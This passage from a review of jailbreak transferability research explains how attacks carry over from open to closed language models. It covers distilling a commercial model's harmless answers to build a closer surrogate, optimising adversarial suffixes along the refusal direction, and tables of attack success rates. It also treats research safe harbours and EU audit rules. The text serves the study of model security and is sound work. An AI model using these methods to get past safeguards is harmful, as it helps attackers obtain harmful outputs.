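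*One Leak Away* (2025) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks. It trained classifiers on the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model to predict which jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions of it. On a version left out of the training, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time. How useful that accuracy is depends on how often jailbreaks transfer anyway, because if three-quarters of them do, always predicting success would also be right 75% of the time.

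Outsiders cannot see the internal activity of closed models, so they cannot measure the models' similarity as Angell and colleagues did. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) proposes comparing models by their behaviour instead, which requires only black-box access. The method optimises defences on a few representative models, then gives every other model the defence of its nearest neighbour.

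### Training a surrogate to resemble its target

A correlation does not show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase the similarity. They fine-tuned a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a process called distillation. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because training on harmless answers alone would have destroyed the student's safety training. The teacher never received a harmful request, so an attacker who copied a commercial model this way would not have to send it any until the final attack.

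The researchers used three pairs of open models, each with a teacher and student from different families. In the largest pair, with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the models went from sharing about 44 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours to about 59. In the other pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

Transfer also increased in all three pairs, but the two tests of it show different things. One test used the original prompts, 10,329 in all, and averaged the teacher scores of those that were strong against the student. Neither the prompts nor the teacher changed during distillation, so no prompt became more effective against the teacher. The average rose because the student became better at identifying prompts that work on the teacher.

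The other test is better evidence that distillation helps an attacker. The researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to make new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, then tried them on the teacher. The suffixes made after distillation transferred better in every pair. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest models, almost 50% for the next pair, and larger still for the biggest.

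Even this does not prove that similarity causes transfer, since distillation changes many things about a student model at once. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. The researchers suggest that their similarity measure, which covers only one layer, misses part of what changes.

A distilled student can also pick up its teacher's resistance to jailbreaks. Qwen2.5 7B was very vulnerable to a well-known role-play jailbreak that Llama 3.1 8B refused. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse the jailbreak too. Angell presented this as a single example, and other jailbreaks may behave differently.

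Distillation resembles Papernot and colleagues' 2016 attack on image services and the link between Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 is less similar, because it learned the safe model's refusals but not its resistance to adversarial suffixes. A student model distilled on harmless answers also learns nothing about the filters around a commercial model.

### How a suffix moves a model away from refusal

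*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* offers a more detailed explanation for suffixes. It relies on a model's refusal direction, v, which is the average internal activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If a is the model's activity on a given input, then the push of a suffix is

push = a(request) · v − a(request with suffix) · v.

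For example, if v is (1, 0) and a suffix changes the activity from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the push is 3 − 1 = 2. The activity also moves sideways by 1, which does not count towards the push.

The researchers made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Suffixes with a stronger push succeeded more often on all four. With the other factors at their averages, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by about 37 on Llama 2 7B. Similarity in meaning between two requests made little difference to whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

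Most of this evidence concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model. The researchers analysed transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. A stronger push was again associated with success when they moved suffixes from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes worked in the other direction to show a pattern.

They also changed Greedy Coordinate Gradient to reward a stronger push. At the best of six settings, successes on Llama 3.2 rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations (1.4% to 2.1%). The two settings that gave the push the most weight did worse than the unmodified attack. The push therefore seems to have some causal effect, but strengthening it is far from a reliable way to produce attacks that work on any model.

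Llama 3.2 was the more resistant of the two models, so this case fits the pattern in others, where attacks transfer more readily from more resistant models to less resistant ones. In *ContextualJailbreak*, conversations from gpt-oss-120B usually worked on Qwen3-8B, but conversations from Qwen3-8B hardly ever worked on gpt-oss-120B. In Gray Swan's competition, the attacks that transferred most widely came from the most resistant models.

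### The capability gap

An attacker's ability may matter as well as the target's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models fine-tuned to stop refusing, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four methods of attack in ordinary language and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They wrote their attacks for each target, so the study measures how well an attack method transfers, whereas Angell and colleagues mostly replayed fixed prompts.

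Panfilov and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

For a typical target, the success rate s follows

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

According to this formula, an attacker that scores 62% on the test would succeed on about 31% of requests against a target with the same score, but on only about 5% against a target that scores 85%. An attacker that scores 85% would succeed on about 80% of requests against a target that scores 62%.

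A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results on closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. This is one of the few times that measurements on open models have predicted success rates on closed ones. But every closed model was more capable than every attacker, so the comparison covered only the part of the curve where success rates are low.

Four early Llama models were far more resistant than the curve predicts. The researchers attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which agrees with what Meade and colleagues found for suffixes. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

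Several later results do not fit the curve well. In *ContextualJailbreak*, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote conversations that broke the much larger gpt-oss-120B on 90% of requests, although it had 100 attempts and feedback from a stronger judge. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded about three times as often on Gemini 3 Pro as on GPT-5.4, and few people would attribute that to a difference in general ability. The ability gap between attacker and target may explain why weak models are easier to break than strong ones, but it explains much less of the variation among the strongest.

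### Meaning and exact wording

Text attacks that depend on meaning have generally carried over better than those that depend on exact tokens. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the 2026 conference version of Angell and colleagues' study, reports that jailbreaks using a persona transferred far more often than those using a cipher. It suggests that attacks in ordinary language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers rely on the quirks of one model. Another, simpler reason is that a weaker model may not understand a disguised request well enough to give a harmful answer.

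Lin et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, similarly blame the poor transfer of optimised sequences on overfitting to the source model. Differences in tokenization may also reduce transfer. Llama and Qwen divide text into tokens differently, so a gibberish suffix made for one becomes a different token sequence in the other, while an ordinary sentence keeps its meaning however it is divided. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes text, unlike images, as entering models through a shared tokenizer, but Llama and Qwen do not share one.

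The results on GPT-5 mostly follow this pattern, although TAP, which also uses ordinary language, failed on it.

Altered images are a bigger exception. People can't read any meaning in the pixel changes, yet O-Attack made GPT-5.4 misdescribe pictures 77% of the time.

### Misperception and compliance

One possible reason for that success is that safety training does not oppose the behaviour. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training does not address errors such as mistaking a butterfly for a sleeping man. In Zhang and colleagues' data poisoning experiments, the only backdoor that did not survive post-training was likewise the one that safety training opposes.

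This explanation works less well for pictures meant to force a model to obey. Schaeffer and colleagues could optimise such a picture against a model with or without safety training, so the training was not what stopped the attack. The rotation theorem suggests that the obstacle is instead differences in how models pass pictures to their language component. Optimising a picture to make a model do something unusual but harmless, such as answering in rhyme, could help separate the two explanations. If that picture also failed to transfer, safety training could not be the main obstacle.

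Harmful fine-tuning is a clear exception to the pattern. It produces the behaviour that safety training opposes, yet it worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on Llama 2. The attacker changes the model's weights, so they do not need an input that gets past its training.

### Old targets and new ones

Older models were usually easier to attack. The suffix by Xu and colleagues succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, and M-Attack's success rate on pictures was much lower against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-4o.

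Age alone does not explain these drops. Newer models are also more capable, have had different safety training, and often have stronger filters around them. Their developers have had time to study the published attacks.

Some newer models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7, were more vulnerable to certain attacks than earlier versions. A company's next model may therefore be weak against an attack that its current model resists.

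### Models and whole systems

A low success rate on a commercial system may be due to its filters rather than its model. In the layered calculation, for example, filters reduced a 70% compliance rate to a 3.5% chance of a harmful answer. The finding about the model would still be correct, but someone who saw only the 3.5% might conclude that the finding had not transferred.

However, not every commercial system has effective filters, and DeepSeek's API evidently lacked them. Even a strong classifier for weapons information would do little against a picture altered to hide what it shows.

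Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers because distillation can expose weaknesses that more safety training may not fix. Attackers can get past classifiers too, as they did with Model Armor, but a company can update a classifier without retraining the main model.

### One company and another

Differences between companies' systems are often larger than the difference between open and closed models, as in Gray Swan's competition. But how the companies rank depends on the attack. The table gives success rates from five tests. The tests used different models and scoring rules, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

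| Test | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | 17.5% (Opus 4.7) | 70% (GPT-5) | 70% (3 Flash) |
| *JailBound* | 20.8% (Sonnet 4.5) | 29.5% (GPT-4.1) | 36.2% (2.5 Pro) |
| Cisco's multi-turn attacks | 11.2% (Opus 4.5) | 24.7% (GPT-5.4) | 73.4% (3 Pro) |
| O-Attack's altered pictures | 81.6% (Sonnet 4.6) | 77.2% (GPT-5.4) | 80.9% (3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Harmful text in a flowchart | 67.5% (Opus 4.8) | 71.4% (GPT-5.5) | 37.0% (3.1 Pro) |

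Claude had the lowest attack success rate in all three text tests, but its advantage disappeared with altered pictures, and Gemini was the most resistant to flowcharts. No single measure of how secure or capable each company's models are can explain these results. Companies may have concentrated on different attacks, or their models may process pictures in different ways. Either way, a low success rate for text jailbreaks on one company's system is weak evidence of how that system will handle pictures or how another company's system will handle the same text.

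## How outside researchers can make credible claims about closed systems

A sound study of an open model may support only a narrow claim about ChatGPT or Claude. The claims researchers can justify depend on which system they tested, how many attempts they made and what they compared the results with.

### Six designs and the claims they support

The table lists the designs by how much evidence they usually give about a commercial system, from least to most. The percentages are invented.

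| What the researcher tests | What the author can write |
|---|---|
| One open model | "The attack worked on 60% of our requests to this model." |
| Several open models, some of them held out while developing the attack | "The attack also worked on open models that we had not used to develop it." |
| An open model labelled a proxy for a closed one | "The attack carried over from one open model to another." |
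| A dated snapshot, through the API | "Between these dates, the attack worked on 20% of our requests to this version through this API." |
| The consumer product | "In this week, a user of the app could get these answers." |
| A system to which the company gives deeper access | "The model complied with 60% of requests, and the filters blocked most of the harmful answers." |

Testing an attack on held-out models gives better evidence that it generalizes, because the researcher cannot have tuned the attack to them. But the number of models limits how strong a claim the researcher can make, however many requests each model receives. Suppose an attack works on all five held-out models. Even if those five were a random sample of open models, the researcher could be 95% confident only that the attack works on at least 55% of open models, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. With 20 successes out of 20, the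 figure rises to 86%. Real samples are not random, and no sample of open models includes a commercial system. A held-out set is most informative if it includes models from different developers and at least one model that is hard to break.

Calling an open model a proxy for a closed one does not show that the two behave alike. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a 15% success rate on Qwen3-8B, plus or minus two percentage points. The abstract correctly calls Qwen3-8B a separate target model, but a figure caption calls it a "closed-weight target", although anyone can download it. The two-point margin comes from ten runs with different random seeds. More runs would narrow it, but they would not show whether Qwen3-8B resembles GPT or Claude.

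The paper also names two different surrogates. The methods section gives Tulu3-8B-DPO, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, while the results give Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the surrogate was the Qwen model, the 15% measures transfer between two models from the same developer, which may be easier than transfer to another company's model. The surrogate also affects how far the attack's success rate fell in transfer, because Greedy Coordinate Gradient worked on 99% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B but 52% of requests to the Tulu model.

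Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that more computing would not have raised the rate, because success on Qwen3-8B levelled off after the first few steps. But their search ran for at most ten steps, whereas success on closed models in the 2023 suffix study kept rising for roughly the first 250. Their results support only the claim that strings from a very short search on one open model worked on 15% of requests to another. They leave tests on leading closed models to future work.

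A researcher could justify calling an open model a "proxy" for a closed one by running the same varied set of attacks on both and showing that success on the open model predicts success on the closed one. This requires some access to the closed system, but far less than developing every attack on it would.

Testing a dated snapshot keeps the model constant, but the filters around it may still change. Researchers therefore need to report the exact model version, test dates, settings, system prompt, account type and any intermediary service. A result on one version is also poor evidence about a model released three years later.

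Testing the consumer product shows most directly what users can encounter, but it is the hardest test to repeat and rarely reveals which part of the system failed. An API test can be better for studying causes. With deeper access, a researcher can switch filters on and off and measure each part's contribution. But the company chooses who gets this access and often sets the terms, so the researcher should state what access the company refused, who paid for the work and whether the company could change the text.

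### How much 40 attempts can show

A success rate from a small sample needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near zero. If a fraction p of n attempts succeed, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

In *ContextualJailbreak*, 7 of 40 replayed conversations (17.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.7. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for that success rate is about 9% to 32%.

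| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 40 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 17.5% | 9% to 32% |
| 28 of 40 (GPT-5) | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

The first two intervals do not overlap, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gap is much less certain. GPT-5's rate was four times Claude's, but a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from two to eight.

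An attack that fails 300 times in a row may still work occasionally. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A 1% success rate matters if an attacker can try many times. To lower the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate from about 1% to about 0.1%, a tester would need around 3,000 attempts without a success.

These calculations treat the attempts as independent. Sending each of 40 conversations ten times produces 400 answers, but answers to the same conversation tend to agree. The effective number of attempts is roughly

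n = k · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of conversations, m the number of answers to each, and ρ the correlation between answers to the same conversation. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 answers are worth about 73 independent ones. An observed rate of 17.5% then has an interval of about 10% to 28%. Treating all 400 as independent would wrongly narrow it to 14% to 22%.

Repeated sampling is still worthwhile because it separates conversations that always work from those that work occasionally. But adding new requests usually narrows the interval more than collecting extra answers to old ones. Neither corrects for a biased choice of requests, such as replaying only the conversations that had already succeeded on the surrogate.

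### Baselines, judges and failed transfers

Suppose 12 of 40 requests succeed with an attack and 5 of 40 succeed without it. The attack seems to add 17.5 percentage points to the success rate. Without the baseline, readers would see only a 30% success rate. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 35 points, so the attack may have added nothing. A paired analysis can be more precise if the researcher sends the same requests with and without the attack.

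An automatic judge's mistakes matter most on a system that rarely fails. If people check a sample of answers from each target, the researcher can estimate how often the judge catches harmful answers and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones, then correct the measured rate:

true rate ≈ (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, a measured rate of harmful answers of 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 65%, but a measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of only about 1.2%. In the second case, most of the reported successes are harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged.

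When successes are few, human reviewers should check all of them, along with a random sample of the failures, without knowing which system produced which answer. A second judge model, preferably from another developer, helps find doubtful cases, but both judges can make the same mistake. Publishing the full distribution of scores lets readers apply their own threshold, and the choice of threshold can change a success rate by more than two-thirds.

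Papers should also report failed transfers. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of an attack on a closed model, 40 times each, and every version has a true success rate of 5%. There is about a 63% chance that at least one version will score 12.5% or higher by luck. A paper that reported only that version would make the attack look at least 2.5 times as successful as it is. Researchers can avoid this by picking the best version on one set of requests, measuring it on a new set, and listing every version and target they tried.

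### Testing a system that can change

A company can change its filters or hidden instructions during an experiment without announcing it. A researcher who runs all the plain requests on Monday and all the attacks on Friday may mistake such a change for an effect of the attack. Sending both kinds of request in random order avoids this. Repeating a fixed set of harmless and borderline requests at the start, middle and end of the experiment can reveal a change, including a stricter setting applied to the researcher's account.

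Hidden filters also make it hard to attribute results to the model. *ContextualJailbreak* assumes that the commercial APIs may have unknown filters or hidden instructions. Researchers who cannot see these can at least count written refusals, error codes and empty answers separately. They should attribute the combined result to the system, not to the model alone.

Account bans can interrupt and distort research. By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing suspended accounts could cost hundreds of dollars.

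Researchers responded by choosing safer subjects. Longpre and colleagues found that most testing was on Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could run privately, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They also describe an incentive to study milder attacks. They based this account on informal discussions and acknowledge that it leaves out people the rules deterred altogether. If this pattern persists, published studies will cover strict companies and dangerous requests less well than tolerant companies and mild requests.

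Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now invite outsiders to attack their models. These programmes remove some of the legal risk, but the company usually chooses the target, the forbidden questions and the definition of success. An outsider who wants to test another kind of harm may still lack permission.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises by companies. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In the United States, this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. In a technical safe harbour, the company also makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers' accounts and reinstates any it suspended by mistake.

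Protection from lawsuits and protection from losing account access both matter, because a researcher who can't be sued may still lose the account needed for the experiment. Neither protects researchers from criminal law, which in some places prohibits generating certain material even for a test.

Companies have reason for concern, because their terms of service are meant to stop malicious users and a researcher's harmful requests can look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues reply that companies could let universities and other trusted organisations approve researchers, using API keys that trace misuse to the organisation responsible. Companies could also review a researcher's conduct after a suspension. In either case, the company should not be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith.

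OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it builds partly on a 2022 US Justice Department policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The standard could spare each company from drafting its own terms, but it protects researchers only where a company has adopted it, so they still have to check the rules for each system.

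### Disclosing a flaw without spreading the attack

Readers need enough detail to judge a result, but publishing a working jailbreak can also help attackers. A researcher can publish the procedure, success rates and scoring rules while giving the exact prompts only to the company and a trusted checker. The checker can then confirm that the attack works before the company blocks it. Dated records also matter, because nobody may be able to repeat the test afterwards.

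Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers report a flaw promptly and keep its details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This gives the operator of a closed system time to respond. The delay helps much less with an open model, because nobody can repair the copies already downloaded. Publishing details of an attack that works on both therefore calls for caution even after the company has fixed its closed system.

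### Why answers alone may not be enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs leave too much untested. There are so many possible inputs that failing to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists. These auditors also cannot study a filter separately from the model. A company that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

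Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can compare answers given to conservative and liberal users, but can never try every question. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, that is some evidence that the model is not using the information, but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

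They also want auditors to see documents, training data and the results of internal tests. This information matters more than access to the weights for some questions, such as whether 250 poisoned documents could affect a commercial model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the minimum requirement because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum need not be sufficient. But the paper goes too far in saying the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the same version, filters and hidden instructions that users get.

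Companies worry that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets, and people could misuse a leaked model. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues propose ways to give auditors access to a closed model without handing over a copy. Auditors could run their analyses on the company's servers, or develop them on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. They could also work on site at the company, as international nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues concede that the technical approaches need more research. Some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights,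 so companies would need a way to object to particular requests.

### Outside testing under the EU code

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the people who led its drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

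The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release. A signatory is exempt if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it fails to find qualified testers despite an early search. Where appropriate, testers should get the system prompt, the model's gradients and internal activity, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most tests.

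After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could then compare the two to measure how much the safeguards lower the attack success rate, which ordinary customers usually cannot do.

The code also protects these evaluators. A signatory may not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against them through lawsuits or account restrictions. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service and must follow the company's disclosure procedure, among other conditions. The company normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

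These promises do not cover everyone with an account. The company sets and publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the testing concerns large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation. The code would probably not help a student testing whether altered photographs fool a shopping site.

The exception for similar models sets out when a finding on one model carries over to another. A company can rely on an earlier assessment only if the new model scores no higher on relevant tests of ability, apart from negligible or harmless differences, raises no materially different risk scenario, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The company must also know the earlier model in detail. Outsiders comparing an open model with GPT or Claude cannot meet that condition for the closed model.

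Even when these conditions are met, changes in resistance to attack may go unnoticed, such as the sharp rise in one image-based jailbreak's success rate between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A company cannot account for a difference it has not discovered, and a test of general ability would not necessarily have predicted that rise.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

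The AI Office is still deciding who should do the testing and on what terms. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report from October 2026, describes plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. A workshop planned for January 2027 will cover embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks what these evaluators should be free to publish and when a company may remove or delay material.

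Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access will not be enough while companies set their own definitions of "safe" and decide when testing can stop. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices so that regulators can compare them. Disclosing choices such as the scoring threshold and the number of attempts would also help researchers.

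### What a company owes in reply

A company may respond to an open-model study by saying that the finding does not apply to its system. That claim also needs evidence. Having a filter does not show how often it works.

Replaying the published prompts is a weak test, because even if they fail, a new search might find others that work. A more convincing test would rerun the whole attack procedure on the complete system and let the attack adapt to the safeguards. The write-up would include the system version, dates, number of attempts and scoring rule. Comparing results with the filters on and off would show how much of the protection comes from the filters.

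One confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that a system can fail. Estimating how often it fails requires a fair sample, and showing that failures are very rare requires a large one. If nobody has tested the closed system, an open-model result is a reason to test it, but does not establish that it is vulnerable or safe.

A company can support its reply by showing a working attack or its filter settings to a regulator or an independent tester instead of publishing them. Under the EU code, signatories already have to give the AI Office a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation. Five examples can help a reader understand a test, but they are far too few to verify a low failure rate, though the AI Office can ask for more.

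The company is also best placed to run the decisive test for attacks that need gradients, because it can search for them directly on its own model, first without the filters and then with them.
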